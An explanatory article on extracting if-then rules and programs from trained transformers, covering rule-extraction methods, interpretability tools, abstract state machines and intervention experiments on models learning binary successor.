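# Extracting if-then rules, pattern detectors and programs from trained transformers

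## What it means to extract a rule from a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as sentences, strings of digits or lines of code. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from that design. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, large arrays of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the network's predictions fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network carries out. Rule extraction means trying to recover that procedure in a form a person can read, usually as if-then statements and sometimes as a whole program.

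### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer takes in tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a word or part of a word in a language model, but it is a single letter, digit or bracket in the small models that much of this research uses. Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote out a transformer's whole computation as pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. The pseudocode for a GPT-style model takes fewer than fifty lines, including training.

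The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table called the embedding. It then adds a second vector, the position code, which depends only on the token's position. Without position codes, the order of the tokens would make no difference. Vaswani and colleagues computed theirs from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, partly because they hoped the model would handle sequences longer than those in training. Other transformers learn one vector per position, so they have a hard limit on length set by the number of vectors in the table.

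The sum of the two vectors is the starting value of the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream is a running vector at each position, 512 numbers long in the original 2017 model, to which every layer adds its output. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a researcher can work out how much each component contributed to the result, though only approximately, because a step called layer normalisation rescales the values. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, rescales a copy of the stream before each component uses it, while the 2017 model rescales the stream itself after each addition.

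Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Attention happens in units called heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For position $t$ it then computes

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\,v_i$$

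where $d$ is the length of a query. The weight $a_{t,i}$ is large when the query at $t$ matches the key at $i$, and the output $o_t$ is an average of the values under those weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. With 64 random entries of unit variance in each vector, the dot product has a standard deviation of 8, and scores that large can push the exponentials into a range where training makes little progress.

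A head looks more like a rule when one score is much larger than the others. Suppose a head compares three positions and the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0. The first position gets 79% of the weight, and the other two share the rest. If the scores are 8, 0 and 0, the first position gets 99.9%, and the head in effect performs a lookup, finding the position whose key matches and copying its value. Trained heads can fall anywhere between these cases, so an if-then statement about a head is an approximation, though it may be a very good one.

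The MLP in the original design computes $W_2\max(0,\,W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. Each row of $W_1$, with its bias, defines one MLP neuron. The neuron outputs zero unless a weighted sum of the stream's entries passes a threshold. Otherwise, the network adds the corresponding column of $W_2$ to the stream, in proportion to the neuron's output. This has the form of an if-then rule (if enough of one pattern is present, add another). The original model had 2,048 of these neurons in every layer. GPT-2 uses a smoother function than $\max(0,\cdot)$, which makes the threshold less sharp.

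After the last layer, another learned matrix turns the vector at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax, the same exponentiate-and-normalise operation used in the attention formula, turns these scores into probabilities. The model emits either the most probable token or one sampled from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs again. It stops when it emits a special end token.

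The 2017 transformer has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. Each encoder position can attend to every other, while each decoder position attends to the output so far and to the encoder's final vectors. A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 has no encoder and treats prompt and output as a single sequence, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In an encoder-decoder, the encoder can therefore compute a rule that tests only the input, but the decoder must compute any rule that tests what the model has already written. A decoder-only model computes both kinds of rule in the same stack of layers.

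### The two halves of a rule

A rule consists of a condition on the model's input or internal state and what the model does when the condition holds. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2023) gives a very simple example: if the sequence to be generated is complete, generate the end token. The part that determines whether the sequence is complete is what the paper calls the pattern classifier. Writing the end token is the per-step operation. On other steps, the operation might be to copy a token from the input or to write a fixed symbol. A pattern classifier may be a single neuron or head, or a computation that runs across several layers without a clear boundary.

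A full set of such rules amounts to a program. It can be written, for example, as an abstract state machine (a finite set of if-then updates), in RASP (a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's), or as a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states and a fixed table of transitions).

Most of the difficulty is in defining "complete." Suppose a model is trained to copy a string of letters and then stop, and every training string has exactly three letters, all different. At least three tests for completeness would fit the training data perfectly. The table shows how many letters the model would write before the end token under each test.

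| Test for "complete" | Input `bca` | Input `aba` | Input `abcd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is as long as the input | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The last letter written equals the input's last letter | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Three letters stand in the output | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The tests always agree on strings like `bca`, so the training data doesn't favour the one the task's designer intended. Only an input of a kind absent from training, such as `aba` or `abcd`, can distinguish them. A model that counts to three has learned a shortcut, a procedure that works on the training inputs but isn't the intended algorithm. It will also fail at length generalization, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in training.

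Logicians call a description of a function extensional if it lists input-output pairs and intensional if it gives a condition. Zhang and colleagues apply this distinction to recursive functions, which call themselves on smaller parts of their input. The training pairs are only a partial extensional description of such a function, and the condition that triggers a recursive call appears in neither the data nor the training objective. A researcher studying the trained model has a similar problem, because running it on more inputs produces more instances but not the condition. A well-chosen input like `aba` can still rule out a candidate condition.

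### Opening the network or only querying it

Rule extraction is older than the transformer. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988, followed by a wave of work in the 1990s, a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit shallow networks without attention, and they typically produce rules like "if $x_1$ and $x_5$ are true and $x_2$ is false, the class is $o_1$".

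*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the classification that most later surveys adopted. It has five criteria: the form of the rules, how far the method uses the network's internals, whether it needs a special architecture or training regime, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it takes. Later surveys have mainly kept the second criterion, which separates three kinds of method. Decompositional methods extract a rule for each unit in the network and chain these rules together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs in response to queries. Eclectic methods use the network's internals to help a learning algorithm find rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

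A decompositional method looks for combinations of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs B, C and D, each with weight 4, and switches on when the total weight of its active inputs exceeds 7. One active input gives 4 and two give 8, so the rule is "if at least 2 of B, C and D hold, the unit is on". In general the method has to search the subsets of a unit's incoming connections, and twenty connections have more than a million subsets. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich note in a later chapter, *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, that limits on the search reduce the computation but can miss important rules.

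The method also requires that each unit's output be treated as a yes or no. It is poorly suited to transformers because the entries of the residual stream are continuous, a single MLP neuron in the 2017 model takes 512 of them as input, and attention weights change with every input, so there is no fixed set of connection strengths between positions to search.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a well-known pedagogical method. TREPAN grows a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. At each branching point, it generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests above that point, has the network classify them, and picks the test that best separates the classes. It considers at least 1,000 cases per branching point, so it doesn't run short of data deep in the tree as ordinary tree learners do. TREPAN needs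 only the network's classifications, so it works with any architecture. It draws each input variable from that variable's own distribution in the training data, subject to the tests already chosen, so combinations that rarely come up this way will have little influence on the tree.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Craven and Shavlik scored their trees on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the tree gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong.

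Fidelity, or how often a rule agrees with the model, is the relevant measure for describing a model, and a rule that is more accurate on the task can have lower fidelity. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no inputs. Rule A is right on all 100, so it agrees with the model on 90 and reproduces none of its ten errors. Rule B is right on only 88 but agrees with the model on 98. The model must be right on both inputs where they disagree, since otherwise Rule B would be right on more than 88, so Rule B reproduces all ten errors. Rule B is therefore more useful to anyone who wants to know what the model does and where it will fail, even though Rule A is better at the task.

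TREPAN's results include a real case of this kind. On heart-disease records, its tree had an accuracy of 81.8% and a fidelity of 94.1%. On a task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, its accuracy was 87.6% and its fidelity only 85.7%, so its predictions matched the correct labels more often than they matched the network's predictions. The network's own accuracy was 90.6%. Because a stretch of DNA either is a promoter or is not, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree, and the three promoter percentages therefore imply that the tree was right on about 60% of the cases the network got wrong. Getting those cases right is useful in a classifier, but it makes the tree a poor account of the network's mistakes.

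Fidelity also depends on whether it is measured per token or per complete output. If mismatches are independent, a rule that matches the model on 99% of tokens will match it on only about 82% of twenty-token outputs. Fidelity depends on the test inputs as well. If a model copies strings like `bca` perfectly, all three stopping tests in the table have 100% fidelity on those strings.

### Tools for examining a model's internals

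To check more than whether a rule and a transformer give the same outputs, researchers record or alter the transformer's internal computations during a run. The easiest thing to inspect is an attention map, which shows the weights $a_{t,i}$. Zhang and colleagues treat these maps as a source of hypotheses because the maps show correlations but not causes.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded activations, the numbers inside the network during a run. In the copying example, a researcher would save the residual stream at many steps, label each step "complete" or "incomplete", and fit a single weighted sum that separates the two. If the probe succeeds on new runs, the information is present at that point in the network, though the model may not use it.

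Interventions directly test whether a model uses a rule. In token perturbation, a researcher changes, inserts or deletes a token in the input or in the output written so far, then watches how generation continues. Suppose the copying model has written the `a` of `abcd` and a researcher replaces that letter with `d`. A model that stops when the last letters of the input and output match should stop at once, while one that stops when their lengths match should continue. Researchers can also perturb position codes by giving a token the code of another position.

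Ablation removes a component, typically by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the copying model then runs past the end of the string, the component played some part in stopping. Its exact role is harder to determine, because ablation can disrupt a model for incidental reasons, and a second component may compensate for the loss and hide what the first one did.

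Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, records an activation in one run and inserts it at the same place in the other. After three letters, the model has finished copying `abc` but not `abcd`. If moving one head's output from the `abc` run into the `abcd` run makes the model write the end token instead of `d`, the decision to stop depends on information in that output.

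All of these tools need a choice of what to record or replace, and single neurons are often a bad choice because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder offers other units. In the form that Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, use, it rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j + \text{error}, \qquad f_j(x) = \max(0,\ x\cdot\tilde d_j)$$

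Each $d_j$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the $d_j$ and $\tilde d_j$ together to keep the error small, with a penalty that pushes most of the $f_j(x)$ to zero on any given input. Researchers call the resulting directions "features" and treat each one as a variable that might appear in a rule.

However, features don't come with descriptions. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common, a method that Friedman and colleagues consider subjective and often incomplete. The extensional problem applies to individual features too, because the texts that activate a feature don't show which word would have switched it off if it had been present.

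## Abstract state machines as a notation for each step

Rules extracted from a transformer may mention tokens, positions, attention heads or features, so a notation for them has to work at any of these levels. Zhang and colleagues chose abstract state machines (ASMs), which the logician Yuri Gurevich began developing in the 1980s to give computer programs a precise meaning. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any program, but it reads and writes one symbol at a time, which tends to obscure the idea behind the program. Gurevich wanted a machine that could follow any algorithm step for step in the algorithm's own terms. Gurevich (1995), in *Evolving Algebras 1993*, defined ASMs under their earlier name, "evolving algebras".

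### States, locations and updates

The state of an ASM is a set of elements, called the universe, together with a finite list of named functions on that set. The universe can contain any elements, such as tokens, numbers or matrices, and always contains true, false and undef, which stands for a missing value. A function without arguments serves as a variable, and a function whose values are always true or false serves as a condition. Suppose `in(i)` gives the token at position $i$ of an input. For the input `bca`, `in(2)` is `c` and `in(4)` is undef.

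A location is a function name with particular arguments, such as `in` with 2. An update puts a new value into one location, and a rule attaches updates to a guard, which is a condition on the state. At each step the machine evaluates all the guards, collects the updates from every rule whose guard holds, and makes all the changes at once. Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor, one of Gurevich's examples, contains the updates `a := b` and `b := a mod b`. Starting from $a=12$ and $b=9$, making both updates at once gives $a=9$ and $b=3$, which leads to the right answer, 3. Making them one after the other would give $a=9$ and $b=0$, and the method would return 9.

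If the enabled rules try to put different values into the same location, the machine changes nothing, so anyone writing extracted rules in this notation must decide what happens when two conditions overlap. Programmers often do this with an "else if" chain, which applies only the first rule whose condition holds. Gurevich shows how to rewrite any such chain as separate rules by adding the negations of the earlier conditions to each later one.

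A finite-state machine is a very restricted ASM. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (Zhang, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) writes it with three locations: the current input symbol, the control state and the output. Its one rule fires whenever an input symbol is present, and looks up the next control state and the output in fixed tables. The machine's memory is limited to the control state, which has finitely many values. An ASM can have any number of locations, including indexed ones like `in(i)`, with values of any type, and its guards can test more than whether an input has arrived.

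### Which algorithms ASMs can express

In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, Gurevich argued that ASMs can express every sequential algorithm, meaning one that does a limited amount of work per step. He proposed three postulates that any such algorithm should satisfy.

Under the sequential-time postulate, $A$ has a set of states, some of them initial, and a function $\tau_A$ that maps each state to the next. Under the abstract-state postulate, every state is a universe with functions, as above. The vocabulary (the list of function names) stays fixed, a step never changes the universe, and $A$ cannot depend on anything the vocabulary leaves out. Replacing the elements with others while preserving all the functions produces a copy of the state, and $A$ must do the same thing to that copy.

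The bounded-exploration postulate limits how much of the state one step can examine. There must be a finite set $T$ of terms, expressions such as `in(i)`, with the property that

$$X \text{ and } Y \text{ agree on every term in } T \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta(A,X)=\Delta(A,Y),$$

where $\Delta(A,X)$ is the set of updates that $A$ makes in state $X$.

Gurevich proved from these postulates that every sequential algorithm has an equivalent ASM, with the same states, the same initial states and the same $\tau_A$. The proof first shows that a step can use only elements that terms in $T$ name. Since the elements have no other identity, the step depends only on which of these terms are equal. There are finitely many patterns of equality, and the ASM has one guarded rule for each. The resulting program may not be readable, because ten terms can have up to 115,975 patterns of equality.

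*Exact Exploration* (2024) notes that the postulates cover all the usual models of sequential computation, as well as idealised algorithms on real numbers and compass-and-straightedge constructions. Whether they cover everything that deserves the name "sequential algorithm" is a matter for argument and examples.

### A generation step as an update

In Zhang and colleagues' proposed mapping, the ASM's universe can include token embeddings and position codes, and its functions can include a transformer's attention and MLP layers. Each generation step is one ASM update, which replaces the output so far, $(v_1,\dots,v_k)$, with $(v_1,\dots,v_{k+1})$. If the model always takes the most probable token, the step is deterministic. If it samples, Gurevich would represent the random choice by an external function, whose values come from the environment rather than the algorithm.

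The guard corresponds to the pattern classifier, and a single neuron can compute a guard. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) constructs a transformer by hand in which some neurons output 1 if $k$ entries of the state match a given pattern of signs and 0 otherwise. With entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and weights $w$ equal to the pattern, $\max(0,\,w\cdot x-k+1)$ does this, because each mismatch lowers the weighted sum by 2. A trained network may not contain neurons that match patterns this exactly.

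### Binary successor, twice

One of Zhang and colleagues' main test cases is binary successor, the function that adds one to a positive binary number. They build numbers from three symbols. `O1` is the number one, `X0` placed before a number $b$ gives $2b$, and `X1` placed before $b$ gives $2b+1$. Read from left to right, the symbols give the binary digits from the least significant to the most significant. Eleven, normally written 1011, becomes `X1 X1 X0 O1`. The recursive definition has one line for each symbol that can come first:

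```
s(O1)   = X0 O1
s(X0 b) = X1 b
s(X1 b) = X0 s(b)
```

The last line is the recursive one, and it holds because $(2b+1)+1 = 2(b+1)$. Applied to eleven, the program runs as follows:

```
s(X1 X1 X0 O1) = X0 s(X1 X0 O1)
               = X0 X0 s(X0 O1)
               = X0 X0 X1 O1
```

The result is 1100, or twelve.

An ASM can compute the same function one output token at a time, with a position `i` that starts at 1 and a flag `carry` that starts as true:

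```
if carry and (in(i) = X1 or in(i) = O1)
    then out(i) := X0,  i := i+1
if carry and in(i) = X0
    then out(i) := X1,  i := i+1,  carry := false
if carry and in(i) = undef
    then out(i) := O1,  i := i+1,  carry := false
if not carry and in(i) ≠ undef
    then out(i) := in(i),  i := i+1
if not carry and in(i) = undef
    then out(i) := end
```

Exactly one guard holds at each step. The third rule is needed only for numbers like 111, whose successor has an extra digit. After the last rule writes the end token, firing it again changes nothing, which is how Gurevich represents a finished run. On the input eleven, the machine takes five steps.

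| Step | `in(i)` | `carry` before | Token written | `carry` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `X1` | true | `X0` | true |
| 2 | `X1` | true | `X0` | true |
| 3 | `X0` | true | `X1` | false |
| 4 | `O1` | false | `O1` | false |
| 5 | undef | false | end | false |

The flag can replace recursion here because every recursive call leaves the same step pending, and the machine can put `X0` in front of the result before going on. Recursion that leaves more varied steps pending needs more memory. Zhang and colleagues also describe recursive ASMs, in which each call gets an agent with its own state while the caller waits. The trace for eleven would use three such agents.

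A transformer has no location named `carry`. It keeps only its tokens and values computed from them between generation steps, so it has to work out the flag again from the input and the output so far. It could use at least two conditions to do this. The first is that the output contains no `X1` or `O1` yet. The second is that the current position is the first, or that the preceding output token is `X0` and the input token at that preceding position is not `X0`. The two conditions agree at every step of every correct run.

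A researcher can tell the two kinds of model apart by editing the output. Suppose the input is `X1 X1 X1 X0 O1`, the output so far is `X0 X0`, and the researcher changes the first output token to `X1`. A model that looks for an earlier `X1` or `O1` will now copy the third input token and write `X1`, while a model that compares the preceding tokens will write `X0`.

### The comparison with Turing machines

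Zhang and colleagues use binary successor to explain why they avoided Turing machines. One could implement the recursion with a stack and the stack on a Turing machine, they write, but the program's purpose would be much harder to see. The complaint is overstated for this function, because a Turing machine that edits the number in place is about as readable as the ASM. It needs one working state and four instructions: on `X1` write `X0` and move right, on `O1` do the same, on `X0` write `X1` and halt, and on a blank write `O1` and halt.

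The argument is stronger when applied to the network. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that a Turing machine with several tapes reads and writes only one symbol per tape in each transition, so it can't compute a whole softmax in a single transition. A Turing-machine account of one generation step would consist mostly of arithmetic on digits.

Theorists who use Turing machines usually want to know what a model could compute in principle, as in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026). In *PENCIL* (2025), each generated token records one Turing-machine step: the new control state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moves. In other constructions, one algorithm step can take several tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) simulates a word RAM, an idealised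 computer whose memory holds words of $w$ bits. If a step writes $K$ blocks of memory, the transformer emits $2Kw+3K+1$ tokens, or 36 for a single block and 16-bit words.

A language model that writes out its reasoning may likewise use many tokens for one meaningful step, in which case treating each token as one update, as Zhang and colleagues do, would be too fine-grained. ASMs can partly accommodate this, since Gurevich proves that for any ASM program there is another, in the same vocabulary, that does two of its steps in one.

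### Every model has an ASM

The freedom to choose the level of description has a cost. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) defines a decoder-only transformer that always picks the most probable token as a single function $\Gamma$ from a string of tokens to the next token. Gurevich lets an algorithm take powerful operations, such as matrix multiplication, as given, so nothing in his theory prevents $\Gamma$ from being a basic function. The whole model is then an ASM with one rule:

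```
if last(context) ≠ end then context := append(context, Γ(context))
```

This satisfies all three postulates and has perfect fidelity on every input, but it explains nothing about the model. A program can also fail by having a separate rule for every case. There are 131,071 positive binary numbers of up to 17 bits, and a table of their successors is also an ASM. So being able to describe a model as an ASM is no evidence that it has learned an algorithm. The five-rule program above is informative because it is short and a reader can carry out its basic functions by hand.

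Gurevich's theory has no measure of readability. He says only that the chosen level of abstraction determines the vocabulary. Boman similarly acknowledges that his division of language-model inference into seven stores of data is not unique and cannot by itself show whether a model memorises, follows an exact algorithm or relies on a heuristic.

The bounded-exploration postulate does give a way to reject a vocabulary. Suppose the proposal is that a model computing binary successor depends only on the position, the current input token and the last token written. At the third step on `X0 X0 X1 O1`, the output so far is `X1 X0` and the correct next token is `X1`. At the third step on `X1 X1 X1 O1`, the output so far is `X0 X0` and the correct next token is `X0`. The three proposed terms have the same values in both cases, so a model that gets both right must depend on something else. Adding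 the preceding input token fixes the proposal. The same test works on models that make mistakes, because it only requires two states in which the proposed terms have the same values but the model writes different tokens. Failing to find such a pair is weaker evidence that the terms are sufficient, because the search may have missed one.

### Attention over inputs of any length

Attention is harder to reconcile with bounded exploration. In *Abstract State Machines Capture Parallel Algorithms*, Blass and Gurevich use "bounded" to mean that the limit depends only on the algorithm, not on its input or state. If each position's key and value have their own locations, a longer input gives an attention head more locations to examine, and no finite $T$ covers them all. Gurevich's example of a program that fails this condition checks in one step whether a graph has isolated points. It changes a single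 true-or-false value but examines the entire graph, so he doesn't count it as sequential.

Binary successor has this problem when the digits are in their usual order. Eleven is then `O1 X0 X1 X1`, and changing an `X0` to `X1` is correct only if every later token is `X1`. The guard has to check that `in(j)` = `X1` for all $j>i$ up to the end of the input. Gurevich's 1995 guide allows such quantified guards as an extension, but they violate bounded exploration when input length is unbounded. A sequential ASM could scan ahead one token at a time before writing anything, but its steps would no longer match the model's generation steps.

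Real models have a maximum context length, so a finite $T$ does exist for them, but it may contain thousands of terms, and fixing the length sets aside the question of length generalization. Alternatively, the search itself can be made a basic function. Gurevich does this for Markov's normal algorithms, which repeatedly replace one piece of a string with another, by treating the test of whether one string occurs anywhere in another as a basic function. Similarly, "the output contains an `X1`" can count as a single term. The search still takes unbounded work, which the notation does not show. That seems acceptable when the hidden operation is as easy to understand as this one, and $\Gamma$ was made a basic function in the same way.

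The third option is to give up the postulate. Blass and Gurevich say it is false for most parallel algorithms, and they analyse a parallel step as many small processes, each of which satisfies a version of it. Their ASMs also have multisets, collections in which an element can occur more than once. Multisets suit attention well because a head's average has to count duplicates. With equal weights, the values 1, 1 and 4 average 2, but an ordinary set would contain only 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Blass and Gurevich still require a fixed limit on how much work happens in sequence within a step, and a transformer's fixed number of layers fits that requirement.

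Zhang and colleagues call each decoding step "naturally a sequential ASM update". That is right if the model is treated as one function or has a fixed maximum length. A parallel ASM fits better if the description includes individual heads and positions and is meant to hold at any length.

### Does all mechanistic analysis use ASMs?

Zhang and colleagues (2024) claim that any mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, "involves working with an ASM". This is plausible as a claim about what the notation can express, because the postulates and their parallel extension are so broad. But that breadth also means we learn little from the claim, since no finding about a network could contradict it.

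It is less convincing as a description of what researchers do. A probe may show that a layer contains information about position, and an ablation may show that a head matters, but neither need identify a guard or an update. ASM theory also leaves open how a high-level description relates to the mechanism beneath it. Causal abstraction, which Boman mentions, formalises that relation. Gurevich's equivalence concerns only states and the steps between them. It can distinguish the two carry conditions above because he doesn't restrict states to those that occur in a run, so an edited output can be a state. But if the states contain only tokens, it cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same condition in different ways. To distinguish them, the researcher has to put activations into the state and treat individual heads or layers as functions, which Zhang and colleagues allow.

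They also propose a more modest test for when nobody can recover the whole program, which is to look only for the pattern classifier that decides when to make a recursive call. A model that truly implements the recursive definition must have such a classifier. Finding one would not prove that the model is recursive, and failing to find one counts against recursion only to the extent that the search could have detected it.

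## Intervention experiments on binary successor and tree traversal

Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on examples of two recursive tasks, binary successor and tree traversal (listing the values stored in a tree in a set order). They then intervened on the models as they generated output, to find out which rules they had learned. Their 2024 paper extended the 2023 one with further tests and an attempt to repair the failures.

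The binary successor models were encoder-decoders with two encoder layers, two decoder layers, two heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They used sine and cosine position encodings, as in the original transformer, and always output the most probable token. Some models learned the natural order, with the most significant digit first, and others learned the reverse order. The largest training set paired every number from 1 to 131,072 with its successor, which covers all numbers of up to 17 bits. An output counted as correct only if every token was right.

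Zhang and colleagues also wanted the models to handle longer numbers than those in training. They put a random amount of padding in front of each input and required the model to reproduce the padding along with the answer, which exposed the model to later position codes. In a preliminary experiment on reversing strings, with training lengths of 10 to 37 and test lengths up to 50, models without the padding did badly on the longer strings. Encoder-decoders also extrapolated better than encoder-only or decoder-only models, so the main experiments used them.

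Consecutive numbers cover the recursive definition unevenly. Half end in 0 and need no recursive call, a quarter need exactly one, and the share keeps halving with each additional call. The carry reaches the top digit only if every digit is 1, which is true of only 17 numbers of up to 17 bits. A model could get all 17 wrong and still score above 99.98% on its training data.

### Recursion heads

Zhang and colleagues drew their first hypotheses from attention maps. For both digit orders, one head in the last decoder layer, which they named a recursion head, had a distinctive attention pattern when a carry was involved.

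In the natural order, eleven is `O1 X0 X1 X1` and its successor is `O1 X1 X0 X0`. The recursion head puts most of its attention weight on the position just before the final run of `X0` tokens, from the start of that run to the end of the output. In the reverse order, the output is `X0 X0 X1 O1`, and the head attends to `X1` tokens already in the output. The first `X1` marks the boundary between the digits that the carry changes and those that stay the same.

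Encoder heads tended to attend to tokens of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues found nothing of interest in the cross-attention maps, which show how the decoder attends to the encoder's output. Yet the model could not do the task without cross-attention, because it is the decoder's only access to the input, so attention maps can establish little about how much a component matters.

### Changing tokens and position codes

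Zhang and colleagues intervened on the decoder side, during generation. In the natural order, they first flipped, inserted or removed tokens in the output written so far. The model could still generate the rest of the sequence correctly, so its decisions did not depend much on what the earlier tokens were.

Position codes mattered far more. When the researchers moved the code of the last position before the carry to a random place in the output, the model behaved as if the carry began there, writing one `X1` and then a run of `X0` tokens. When they gave a token in the middle of the sequence the code that normally comes just before the end, the model immediately wrote the end token.

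From these results they reconstructed the following procedure. The encoder works out two positions from the input: $p$, the last position whose token can be copied unchanged, and $n$, the last position of the output. At output position $t$, the decoder then follows these rules:

```
if t ≤ p          then out(t) := in(t)
if t = p+1        then out(t) := X1
if p+1 < t ≤ n    then out(t) := X0
if t > n          then out(t) := end
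```

For eleven, $p$ is 1 and $n$ is 4, which gives `O1 X1 X0 X0`. Every condition compares positions, and no step resembles a recursive call, but the procedure gives the right answer for nearly all numbers.

The reverse-order model depended on its own output. Here the encoder supplies $q$, the position where the first `X1` should go, which is the position of the first `X0` in the input. The reconstructed rules are:

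```
if out contains no X1 and t ≠ q    then out(t) := X0
if out contains no X1 and t = q    then out(t) := X1
if out contains an X1              then out(t) := in(t)
```

To test the third rule, Zhang and colleagues changed `X0` tokens in the carry's run to `X1`, leaving the last one unchanged. If an `X1` in the output signals the model to copy, it should then start copying too early. It did so in about 93.15% of cases, and copied all the remaining tokens correctly. In the rest, it wrote a few `X1` tokens and then made errors. The input tokens in that stretch are also `X1`, so the model may have started by copying in these cases too.

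This rules out a model that decides from the input and the position alone, because the edit changed neither. It is weaker evidence about which of the previous section's two carry conditions the model uses. The first condition is whether the output already contains an `X1`, and the second is how the preceding output token compares with the input. Both predict early copying if the edited token was the one just written, so only edits further back can distinguish them. The recursion head attends to earlier `X1` tokens, which suggests that the model uses the first condition.

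The reverse-order rules are also incomplete. The input `X1 X1 O1` (seven) has no `X0`, so there is no $q$ and the rules would write `X0` forever. The correct program in the previous section has a separate rule for this case, which writes a final `O1`.

### Why all-ones inputs fail

The natural-order procedure also does not cover numbers made up entirely of ones, because it requires a position just before the carry begins and these numbers have none.

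| | Eleven | Fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Input | `O1 X0 X1 X1` | `O1 X1 X1 X1` |
| Part to copy | `O1` | none |
| Correct output | `O1 X1 X0 X0` | `O1 X0 X0 X0 X0` |
| Output with the usual error | | `O1 X0 X0 X0` |

When the model makes an error, it usually omits one `X0`, so it gives eight instead of sixteen as the successor of fifteen. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model still searches for the position before the carry, but that position now lies in the padding in front of the number. Both `X1` and `O1` are then candidates for the first token, and the model outputs `O1` and stops one token too soon.

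Three percentages in this work are easy to confuse. The natural-order model failed on 100% of all-ones inputs. For the natural-order model trained at the higher learning rate, 91% of failures were outputs with one `X0` too few. The 93.15% comes from the interventions on the reverse-order model and does not measure failures. None of these percentages measures the fidelity of the reconstructed rules on ordinary inputs.

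The 2023 abstract describes the 91% as failures that the reconstruction correctly predicts. The reconstruction does succeed in identifying the inputs on which the model should fail, using rules that came from interventions and not from a list of errors. But it does not account for the form of the error. If the model followed the rules literally with $p=0$, it would write `X1` first, and the result would not be a valid number. If it began with `O1` and then wrote `X0` up to the correct $n$, it would get the right answer. The missing `X0` therefore means that the stopping position is also wrong, which the four rules do not explain. One possible explanation, which would need its own test, is that the model ends its output at the position where the input ends, leaving no room for an extra digit unless the output starts in the padding.

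### Learning rates and rare carries

Zhang and colleagues varied a constant $C$ that multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. In natural-order models, the recursion head appeared when $C$ was close to 1 and disappeared when $C$ was small. Models trained at the smaller rate also followed the reconstructed procedure less reliably on long sequences when the researchers swapped position codes. When they restricted training to numbers that needed at most three recursive calls, the low-rate model still reached near-perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy dropped more steeply. The reverse-order models were not sensitive to the learning rate in this way.

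The 2023 paper concludes that different learning rates may produce different algorithms. The 2024 extension more cautiously says that the learning rate affects how precisely the model executes its algorithm. The evidence better supports the second claim, because nobody reconstructed a separate procedure for the models trained at low learning rates. A model without a recursion head might use a different rule, or it might spread the same rule over several heads.

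In the extension, Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the failures on two kinds of rare input. These were numbers consisting only of ones and numbers like eleven, where the carry stops at the second-highest digit. Duplicating these examples in the training data considerably improved accuracy on them in both digit orders, with little effect on other inputs. Giving them more weight in each training update, without adding copies, made the model worse on ordinary inputs.

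They argue that nobody could have picked out these cases beforehand without knowing the model's algorithm. That seems too strong. A carry that extends past the end of a number is an obvious case to test in any addition program, and it has its own line in the recursive definition. The reconstruction was useful mainly for explaining why this particular case fails.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, took a similar approach to decimal arithmetic and had much more success. They trained models with two or three layers on numbers of 5 to 15 digits and found that early versions failed on long chains of carries. They then made rare cases like these 60% of the training data. The extra examples sped up training, but the loss fell substantially only in models with at least two layers and three heads. Of 46 models in the study, 29 made fewer than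 ten errors in a million questions.

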